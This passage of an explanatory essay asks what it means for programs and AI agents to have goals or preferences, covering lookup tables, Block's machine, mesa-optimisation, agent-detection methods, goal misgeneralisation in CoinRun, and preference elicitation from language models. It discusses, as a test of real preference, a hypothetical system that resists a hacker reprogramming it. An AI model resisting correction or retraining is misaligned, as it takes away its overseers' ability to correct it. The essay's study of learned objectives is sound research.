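values = {"apple": 3, "pear": 2, "plum": 1}; return max(stock, key=values.get)
```

Three fruits allow seven non-empty stocks, so a table with seven rows gives the same answers as the ranking version. Raising the pear to 5 in the ranking version changes two answers, for apples and pears and for all three fruits. Making the same change in the table takes two separate edits. Someone who edits only the row for apples and pears gets a program that takes a pear over an apple, but takes the apple if there is also a plum. With twenty fruits, the ranking version stores twenty numbers, while the table needs 1,048,575 rows.

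If a lookup table replaces a program and gives all the same answers, a behaviourist must say that the want is still there, because the answers still fit a utility function. Anyone who thinks a preference explains choices will say that something is missing, because no single thing in the table accounts for both its choice of apples over pears and its choice of apples over plums. It makes the first choice because one row contains the word "apple", and the second because of a different row.

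### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses a much larger table to argue that inner workings matter to intelligence. He imagines the finite set of all strings of sentences that people could type within an hour. A very large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party's remarks are sensible, and stores them in a machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is over.

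The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who appears to be a genius until someone finds out that he is playing two chess grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other.

One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 possibilities, which makes 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable. His argument also doesn't disqualify every creature whose brain works differently from ours, because it only requires that at least one kind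 of processing cannot amount to intelligence.

Block thought desire was an easier case than intelligence, because older arguments had already defeated the behaviourist account of desire. One was that action depends on belief as well as desire, so different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same dispositions, as in the four poker programs.

The comparison with a toaster applies to the fruit table if somebody made the table by running the ranking program, because the table then only repeats a ranking done elsewhere. But Block's argument doesn't depend entirely on where the strings came from, since he allows that they could come into existence without programmers. He also thinks the machine lacks a certain richness of information processing, though he admits he can't say much about what this richness is. The ranking program's comparison of two numbers isn't rich either. His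 argument therefore gives us more reason to deny that the table wants apples than to accept that the ranking program does.

The size of the tables also matters in practice, because a program of a few hundred characters that answers consistently for a million stocks of fruit cannot be storing a million unrelated answers. If we know roughly how large a program is, its behaviour is evidence about its inner workings. Programs that behave alike are most likely to work differently inside when they are small and have few possible inputs.

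### Apparent and computed objectives

In a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov made the general claim that an agent is more than its strategy. He describes the strategy as the normal form of the agent's algorithm, roughly the result of working everything out, as 13 is the result of working out 6 + 7. Nesov strongly suspects that defining an agent's preference requires facts about how it computes its behaviour. He also thinks that a preference, once defined, only needs to rank strategies, however a program might compute them. These views are consistent because a preference can be about behaviour even if the evidence for it is in the code.

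Machine-learning researchers need a similar distinction, because training selects a network for how well it performs and nobody writes its inner steps. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, because its designer already did the searching.

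"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates two objectives that a trained system may have. The behavioural objective is the one the system appears to pursue, or more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The mesa-objective is the one it actually uses in its search ("mesa" because the system is one level below the training process that produced it). Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. For the bottle cap, it is just R_π again, the function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does. Only an optimiser has a mesa-objective. By this definition, the ranking program is a very small optimiser because it searches two fruits for the one with the higher stored number, while the constant program is not an optimiser.

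Suppose engineers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and in these mazes it would behave the same either way. A door-seeking agent and a red-seeking agent would behave differently if the doors were blue and other objects were red. They have different strategies, so they are less alike than the fruit programs. But nobody can test a trained network on every input, so engineers usually face agents that match only on the inputs they have tried. In principle, engineers could inspect an agent's internals to find out which objective it uses before it reaches a blue door.

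Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. A system without a search loop might therefore still have wants, and the ranking program's loop may prove very little about whether that program wants anything.

### What makes an inner state a desire

A loop that finds the highest number might be finding the most expensive fruit, if the numbers are prices. Philosophers have several accounts of what desires are, and we need one to say that the stored numbers represent a desire.

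*Desire* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) explains the traditional idea of direction of fit by comparing beliefs to statements, which are true if they match the world, and desires to commands, which are fulfilled if the world comes to match them. For example, a robot might store the sentence "there is an apple in the bowl" and then find the bowl empty. The sentence was working like a belief if the robot deletes it, and like a desire if the robot fetches an apple. By this test, the ranking program's numbers are neither beliefs nor desires, because the program never compares them with anything outside itself.

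Philosophers disagree about what the comparison literally means, and Lauria and Deonna list this direction of fit among the "dogmas" of the literature on desire. *Pleasure and Desire* rejects it and argues that desires represent the value of the options, correctly or incorrectly. Desires then feed into a calculation of expected value, and only the resulting intention aims at changing the world. This account fits the ranking program better, since the program does compare its numbers. But the value here is adaptive value, and it is hard to see what could make 3 the wrong number for a program that has no needs.

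*Desire* (Schroeder 2006) distinguishes three main answers to what is essential to desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, or that it makes a certain kind of learning possible. The encyclopedia entry describes the action-based theory as the most widely held. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Both fruit programs would then desire to return "apple", but a woman who stutters would also desire to stutter. In a stricter form, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. This excludes both fruit programs, because they believe nothing, but it still counts some things as desires that don't seem to be. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may find herself serving that way, although she very much wants to avoid one.

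Learning-based theories of desire more clearly allow two agents to behave alike and want different things. Fred Dretske proposed that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever led to them. Schroeder, drawing on research into the brain's dopamine system, went further and argued that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive such learning. On this view, a creature that could not move or feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn. Another motionless creature that could not learn would behave identically but want nothing.

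The encyclopedia entry notes that many people find this hard to accept, because we ordinarily connect desire with acting and feeling. The theory also has an awkward consequence for trained programs. If engineers switch off an agent's learning after training, the agent acts as before but, on Schroeder's definition, seems to stop wanting anything. The fruit programs never learned, so by the same definition neither ever wanted an apple.

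On other theories, a desire must have enough of the usual features of desire, but no single feature is essential. For a functionalist, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the causal roles we associate with desires, so two programs that behave alike may want different things. An interpretationist looks for enough of those features in the behaviour of the whole organism, so two programs that differ only in their code want the same things.

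### Who says what a variable stands for?

The love program appears to want to lose because it calls when P_win is low, but this reading depends on the name a programmer gave the variable. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer who acts confidently when his cards are bad. A low number from player_estimate then means she expects to win, and the variable should have been called "P_lose". With that name, the love program becomes a money program that calls whenever it expects to win. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that reading preferences from code works only if the variables mean what they seem to mean. They identify this as the old problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols inside a system come to stand for things outside it.

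Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* that a program with enough internal structure, and good enough connections to the world, has only a few sensible interpretations. Suppose player_estimate learns by lowering the number it gives for Bob's behavior when he then shows a strong hand, and raising it when he shows a weak one. Or suppose it also takes Alice's cards into account and gives a higher number when they are better. Either would be good evidence that the number estimates her chance of winning.

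Armstrong also discusses a harder case from the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice towards the word "dolphin". Her program uses a map of how Bob associates words, picks "New York", and updates the map in the wrong direction every time it learns something new. Taken alone, the map looks designed to make her lose. Armstrong suggests that if the map is part of a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, we could still say she is trying to understand him and failing.

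This answer is reasonable for programs with a lot of structure, but it doesn't help with the ranking program, whose two numbers could be prices as easily as values. It also leaves some decisions to the interpreter. In the comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes that a person's preferences start from the models she forms of situations and the labels of "better" and "worse" that she attaches within them. A critic replies that somebody still has to say which models and labels are hers. If Alice is imagining what Bob wants, some of the labels in her head belong to her picture of Bob. Armstrong describes the step from these labels to the agent's actual preferences as a normative assumption. Looking inside the agent therefore still requires such assumptions, but an assumption about which labels count leaves much less open than one about how rational the agent is.

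### Could a rock run the ranking program?

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact about which program a machine is running. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object can count as running any finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. A rock, for example, is in a slightly different physical condition at each of three successive moments, because it is always exchanging heat and particles with its surroundings. We can label the earliest condition "3 and 2 stored", the next "3 is higher" and the last "return apple". Under this labelling, the rock has gone through the steps of the ranking program. Under other labels, it has gone through the steps of a program that ranks pears higher.

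For systems with inputs and outputs, Putnam drew a narrower conclusion, that any such system could count as running any automaton with the same outward behaviour. This does more damage to the case for looking inside. If Putnam is right, the constant program's hardware is also running the ranking program, and a theory that identifies desires by their place in a computation amounts to behaviourism.

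David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a machine runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right steps from a different starting state, so relabelling the steps it happened to take is not enough. He granted that this requirement alone is too weak for automata without inputs, since a system with a clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore added that when a program's state has several components, separate parts of the machine must correspond to them. To run the ranking program, a machine needs one part for the apple's number and another for the pear's, arranged so that changing only the pear's part to 5 would lead to "pear". Nobody can find such parts in a rock by choosing labels after the event. Chalmers's reply seems to work as an account of which computation a machine carries out, and it gives a principled reason to care about the edit that separated the two fruit programs.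 However, it leaves open what the numbers in that computation are about.

### What an optimising compiler removes

A compiler that turns the ranking program into the constant program removes both numbers without changing the output. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar shortcut for the greedy pair, where the reward function gives 1 to whatever the strategy does. The plain version runs the whole strategy again for each available action to check for a match, so ten actions take ten runs. A wrapper can detect a reward function of this form, skip the evaluation step and run the strategy once, and the program still behaves the same way.

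If wants depend on inner workings, then a routine speed optimization can remove a want without any user noticing. Some people will take this as a refutation of the view. Its defenders can accept the result and compare it to habit. A shopper who once compared two brands of coffee and now picks up the same one without thinking may no longer be weighing anything. But she would start comparing again if the coffee got worse. The ranking program could not adjust in this way even before it was optimized, because its numbers never change while it runs, which is also why the compiler can delete them.

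The compiler has much less freedom if the numbers can change. Suppose the ranking program lowers the apple's number each time a customer brings back a rotten apple. Its later outputs then depend on past returns, so any faster version must track them, even if what it stores no longer looks like a score. A table could avoid this only by listing every possible history, which takes 1,024 rows for just ten customers who each may or may not return an apple. The compiler objection is therefore strong against a want that consists of a few fixed numbers, but much weaker against one that the program revises as it runs.

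## Which programs want anything at all?

The ranking program stores numbers that might be values. Many programs store no such numbers, yet people who watch them soon say what the programs want. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes one such program, which controls a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera across the scene and averages the colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot fires at that part of the scene and then rolls on. After an hour, most observers would say that it wants to rid the world of blue things.

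Alexander then sends the robot into a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and it does the same on every later visit. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would shoot the projector. Next he imagines a lens over the camera that inverts colours, so that yellow objects register as blue. The robot doesn't stop anybody from fitting the lens, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

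We could try to save the goal by rewording it, say as minimising whatever the camera currently registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve by adding terms to a formula until it fits every data point but cannot predict the next one. The reward function that gives 1 to whatever a program does is the extreme case. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, the department had that goal, but the robot's code does not contain it.

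Adding intelligence need not change this. Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence that cannot read the source code and learns about the robot only by watching what it does. The module may decide that it is trying to get rid of blue things, and feel ashamed when the laser starts hitting yellow ones. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) distinguish systems that see themselves as having goals from systems whose goals also shape what they do. They built a program that starts with no notion of goals and works out from a record of its own actions what it could be said to be pursuing. A conclusion reached this way is still an observer's conclusion, even when the observer is part of the system it observes.

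### Tendencies and preferences

One commenter objected that listing the robot's instructions doesn't disprove that it has a goal, any more than listing its atoms would. He argued from control theory, the engineering of systems that keep a quantity near a reference value by acting to reduce the difference. For the robot, the quantity is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and the laser reduces the difference. If some blue objects survived the laser, the robot would fail, but it would still be a control system.

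He used a room thermostat as a comparison. If someone holds a candle near the thermostat, the rest of the room cools while the sensor stays at the set temperature. This supports the idea that the thermostat controls something, but it also shows that it controls the temperature at its sensor, which is probably not what the owner intended.

Alexander answered with a stricter standard. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because making cars would leave more terrorists alive. The blue robot would let the hacker reprogram it. Yudkowsky made the related point in the same discussion that the robot doesn't seem to steer the world towards any particular state when its circumstances change.

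In a sequel, Alexander used this standard to separate preferences from mere tendencies. A man on a diet feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him. If the cookie were replaced by a red button that would teleport one into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it, and he would happily press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies. Alexander calls this a tendency. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the wish. If somebody distracted him until he missed the application deadline, he would be angry later. His wish is much more like a preference.

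Alexander's readers noticed that a desire can meet one half of this standard without meeting the other. Someone who craves heroin will invent new ways to get it, so the craving steers the world across changes of context, but that person might gladly press a button that ended the craving. Another reader admitted to avoiding anti-procrastination techniques for fear that they would work, which makes an unwanted habit look like a goal that protects itself.

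A system can protect a goal only if it foresees that a change would thwart the goal and has some means of preventing the change. A chess program may search millions of positions for a win and still do nothing when a programmer edits its scoring rule, because its model of the world contains only a chessboard. Resistance to change is therefore good evidence that a program has a preference, but a lack of resistance is weak evidence that it has none, especially if the program models only a small part of the world.

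### Thermostats, stances and patterns

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ascribed goals to machines even simpler than the blue robot. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that we may ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Ascribing them is useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He gave a thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK, and it has no beliefs about anything else.

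McCarthy conceded that nobody needs this vocabulary for a thermostat, because its workings are easy to understand. He wanted to include thermostats in the theory for the same reason that mathematicians include 0 and 1 in the number system, even though we would hardly need numbers if we dealt only with empty sets and single objects. He expected the vocabulary to be most useful for machines whose structure we only partly know.

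Dennett's intentional stance is a method for predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there gives us no new predictions. But someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's code can use the stance to predict that it will take an undefended queen.

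In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained in what sense such desires exist. A picture made of dots contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than a list of every dot. "Five black squares, with these few dots wrong" may be such a description. On this view, beliefs and desires are real if they let an observer describe and predict behaviour much more briefly than a full physical account would. Two observers may find different patterns in the same dots and accept different errors. If both predict well, Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about which is right.

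By this standard, neither of the one-line fruit programs wants apples, because "it wants apples" is no shorter or more useful than "it returns apples". The version with twenty fruits does want something, because its ordering is a short description that predicts its answer for every stock. Dennett's standard gives the same result for the giant table that could replace that program.

### Is a preference a fact or a reading?

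Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) goes further than Dennett by treating "this agent has these preferences" as an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. People adopt the intentional stance to predict a system, but an AI designer who wants to satisfy human preferences has to find out what they are, and the most predictive interpretation may not be the right one for that purpose. An AI with access to every video feed might predict and manipulate people perfectly and still describe them as fully rational, and Armstrong thinks this description would not be wrong.

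According to Armstrong, people agree so readily about what others want because evolution gave them all similar machinery for empathy. Interpreting another person is easy with this machinery, just as "Thor is angry" once seemed an easy explanation of lightning, although a full description of an angry god is far more complicated than electromagnetism. The human way of reading people would not be simple for an AI that had to build it from scratch.

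A reader called Veedrac, whose comment had prompted the post, defended the realist view by comparing preferences to temperature. We can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways, including scales on which hotter things get lower numbers, and a preference for simplicity cannot rule those scales out. Some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, a person may have preferences even though many reward functions fit them. Veedrac added that anyone who denied that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony would be making a factual mistake, because liking something is an emotional state that he is really in. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would still not attribute any specific set of preferences to people, and that preferences in a subjective sense are enough for his purposes.

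The analogy works for temperature because physicists can see which way heat flows between two objects, and so tell which is hotter, before they choose a scale. For people, felt liking is a plausible counterpart to heat flow. The fruit programs presumably feel nothing, so a realist about programs needs some other fact that doesn't depend on how an observer labels the outcomes. Three groups of researchers have proposed formal tests that might supply one.

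### Agent or device?

Dennett's stances become a calculation in the work of Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that maps the history so far directly to probabilities for the next output. An agent has a utility function and usually takes an action that is best for it, with some chance ε of taking another. The observer gives every device d a weight w(d) and every utility function u a weight w(u), and adds up how well each predicted the record:

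```
M_device = Σ w(d) · P(outputs | inputs, d)
M_agent  = Σ w(u) · P(outputs | inputs, u)
P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)
```

The last line is Bayes' rule with equal starting odds for agents and devices. Suppose a system runs through five mazes with four exits each and reaches the cheese every time. A cheese-seeking agent that succeeds in 90% of mazes would produce this record with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A device that picks exits at random would do so with probability 0.25⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The odds are therefore about 605 to 1 in favor of the agent.

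But suppose the cheese was behind the left exit all five times. A device that always turns left would produce that record with probability 1, so the odds favor it over the agent by about 1.7 to 1. The observer should then move the cheese. If the system goes left again, the odds for the device rise to about 51 to 1, because the agent had only a 1 in 30 chance of going left (the 10% of errors, shared among three wrong exits). If the system follows the cheese, the hypothesis that it always turns left is ruled out.

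The result depends on the weights the observer chose. The comparison with the left-turning device assumed that the observer had that device in mind from the start. Orseau and colleagues instead average over every habit a device might have and every error rate an agent might have in their experiments. With the same averaging, the five runs have a probability of 1/56 under a device with unknown habits and 1/6 under a cheese-seeking agent of unknown reliability, so the agent leads by about 9 to 1. If the cheese then moves and the system still goes left, the device takes the lead, but only by 1.5 to 1.

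It also matters which goals the observer allows. If leaving by the left exit is one of them, an agent with that goal fits all six runs nearly as well as the left-turning device. Moving the cheese doesn't distinguish the two, so the observer needs another test, such as blocking the direct route and seeing whether the system finds a detour.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with balloons of four colours. Each colour was a possible goal for an agent. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows 4²⁴ different fixed rules. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 for an agent. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the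 odds still strongly favoured an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by reacting to nearby cells.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed agents to change goals midway judged the triangle overwhelmingly more likely to be an agent than a device, while one who allowed each agent only a single fixed goal concluded just as firmly from the same steps that it was a device.

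The most general weighting Orseau and colleagues consider is the usual simplicity prior. The difficulty with it is that a device description is never much longer than the agent description, because adding a fixed piece of code that computes the best action for a given utility function turns any agent into a device. They suggest also penalizing devices for running time, but their scheme doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose an extra penalty for complicated utility functions. They acknowledge that the result is subjective and call it a relative definition of agency.

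### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress. And a method based only on a system's behaviour may attribute goals to things that are optimal by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

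Their own definition of an agent is a system that would adapt its strategy if its actions influenced the world differently. To make this precise, they represent a situation as a causal model, which has a variable for each relevant thing and a mechanism for each variable. A variable's mechanism is the rule by which it depends on its causes, and a decision's mechanism is the system's strategy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system find out about the change, and checks whether its strategy changes too.

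A mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left nine times in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. It will also switch sides if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

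The same experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, so the mouse's position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues count an outcome as wanted for its own sake if the strategy still responds to changes in how the outcome comes about after the experimenter has cut off all the outcome's effects. The strategy must also stop responding once the experimenter cuts off all the decision's effects.

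Nesov had sketched a related idea in the comments under Alexander's post in 2011. He suggested that a fact is one of an agent's goals to the extent that the way the fact depends on the agent's action explains why the agent took that action. By this definition, the blue robot has no goal in shooting, because the future effects of its shots don't explain why it fires. It also fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it keeps shooting at holograms no matter how often the shots do nothing.

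A thermostat fails as well. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained programs the same way. A program usually can't adapt to new consequences once training stops, so they count the training process as the agent rather than the finished program. They agree with Alexander about where the blue robot's goal was but disagree with McCarthy about the thermostat.

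Like Schroeder's theory of desire, this makes a program lose its goals when its engineers stop training it. The answer also depends on what the program receives as input. A finished program that reads a map of the maze can adapt when someone shows it a new map, while one that has memorised a single route cannot. A mouse that badly wants cheese but learns too slowly would look like one that doesn't care. Kenton and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way. Their proof that the procedure identifies all decisions and goals correctly depends on this. Without such assumptions, the procedure may wrongly classify something as a decision.

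*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of "functional agency" on this definition. The term concerns how a system behaves, not whether it has experiences.

The choice of variables matters even when all the assumptions hold. If the model leaves out what the system wants, the procedure labels the nearest causes of that thing as the goal. A model without the cheese would make the mouse seem to want to be on the right. The procedure also merges a human and a robot into a single agent if they pursue exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something is a decision or a goal depends on the chosen variables.

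### How goal-directed is it?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They too start from Dennett's intentional stance. For a given utility function U, they consider a range of imaginary agents, from clumsy to perfect, each of which chooses as randomly as it can while reaching a certain average utility. In the standard kind of decision problem, these are Boltzmann-rational planners, and a single number β sets how strongly they favour better actions. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best of these agents predicts the real system than a random guess does:

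```
MEG = max over β of  E[ Σ ( log P_β(action) − log(1/n) ) ]
```

Here n is the number of actions available at each decision, the sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what the real system does. Suppose a mouse with two possible directions goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best predictor gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 80%, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log 0.5, or about −0.69, for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

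MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same when the utility function is stretched or shifted. It also stays the same when the function is reversed, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 with respect to getting it. They defend this on the grounds that the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark systems that do worse than chance. This is a mild form of the familiar sign-flip problem, since anyone who knows which outcome the mouse reaches can add the sign.

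If nobody knows what the system wants, the observer can choose some target variables, consider every utility function that depends only on them, and take the highest score. For the four-exit mazes, the scores per maze can reach log 4, or about 1.39:

| System | Cheese always on the left, target is getting it | Cheese behind a random exit, target is getting it | Cheese behind a random exit, target is the exit taken |
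| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the cheese nine times in ten | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Picks an exit at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the cheese stays on the left, the left-turning device gets the maximum score for seeking cheese, higher than the real cheese-seeker's. Once the cheese moves around, the device's score falls to 0. If the observer counts the exit taken as a possible goal, the device scores the maximum again, and the cheese-seeker scores 0 because it takes each exit equally often. Any program maximises some function of its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the actions out of the target. They also warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the variable the system is pursuing.

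Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell towards 0 as they made the agent's moves more random. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the score for the true goal also fell, although the agent still acted perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the observer could consider any goal that depended on the agent's location. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so it looked strongly committed to that square alone. Considering more goals raised the score because that single square fitted the agent's behaviour better than the four-square goal it had learned from.

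### The beholder's share

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its weaker examples is a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is then also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That seems harmless, because the score measures evidence, and a maze without cheese provides none about whether a mouse wants cheese.

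Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry? Would it still go for cheese it could not eat until later? An experimenter can test any one of these distinctions by changing the maze, but there is always another distinction to test, and each condition added to the description gives a slightly different goal that fits all the runs so far.

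They also doubt that the formal models can handle several agents at once. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the rival's behavior may depend on the same kind of guess. The method of MacDermott and colleagues models a single decision-maker. Methods for several decision-makers exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

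They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different inner workings can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against reading goals from a network, because the method they set out to criticise, by Xu and Rivera, uses the numbers a network computes while it runs rather than its weights.

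Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, without first attributing goals to anyone. They also mention a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who estimate what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. This would at least distinguish a mouse that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't find it.

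Their main conclusion is that a measurement shows how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This is right about all three tests, but it leaves the observer much less freedom than Armstrong's view does. Two people who agree on the target variables, the class of goals and the mazes must get the same MEG score for the same mouse, whatever goal they would prefer it to have. They can still disagree about whether to include the exit taken among the target variables, and they need a reason from outside the measure to decide, such as how they plan to use the answer.

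## What do language models want, and how has this been tested?

A language model's code describes how to combine a very long list of weights with the text it receives. Training sets the weights, and nobody types in a table of values. In the main stage of training, a training program shows the model a passage of human writing, compares the model's guess at the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Later, developers usually have the model answer questions. They score the answers and shift the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

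We can't tell what a language model wants just from what its developers rewarded. If they rewarded helpful answers, the model may want to be helpful, or it may want the reward. The reward function is part of the training program and determines how the weights change, but a finished model can run for years without anything computing its reward. Training produces a strategy that scored well on the training inputs. Many other strategies would have scored just as well, and they can differ on inputs that never came up.

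### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The agent, a neural network that sees only the pixels on the screen, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

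They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead have failed by losing its abilities. They separate the two cases formally with the agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues. In a small grid, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a strategy that headed for the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

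The reward function correctly rewarded only getting the coin. The agent failed because going right and going to the coin always earned the same reward in the training levels. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to seek the coin without any extra reward information, although it kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. All three remedies depend on someone thinking to create levels where the coin is not at the end.

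Instead of the coin, the original agent might have wanted to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Its network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The training program used these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 screen images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic is the part of the network most like the ranking program's table, and anyone who inferred the agent's goal from it would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

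In another experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward function did not favour colour over shape. The preference came from the network and the training method, and the researchers discovered it only by running the test.

### A utility function from forced choices

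Researchers can question a language model, which they cannot do with a video-game agent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they always presented each pair in both orders because some models favour one letter.

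Five hundred events make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a sample, favouring pairs that their estimates so far could not separate. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way of turning partly inconsistent choices into numbers. It treats the utility of each event as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

```
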